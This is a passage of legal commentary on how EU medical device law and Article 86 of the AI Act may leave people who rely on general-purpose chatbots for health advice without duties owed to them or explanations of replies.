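People who consult a general-purpose chatbot at home may not benefit from any of the later duties. EU device law depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose, so a chatbot not offered for diagnosis or treatment may not be a medical device, even if millions of people use it as one. Article 86 of the AI Act does not help either, because a person who reads a reply and decides to stay at home has made the decision themselves. The Act entitles that person to know that a machine wrote "I suspect reflux", but not to an explanation of why it gave that reply.
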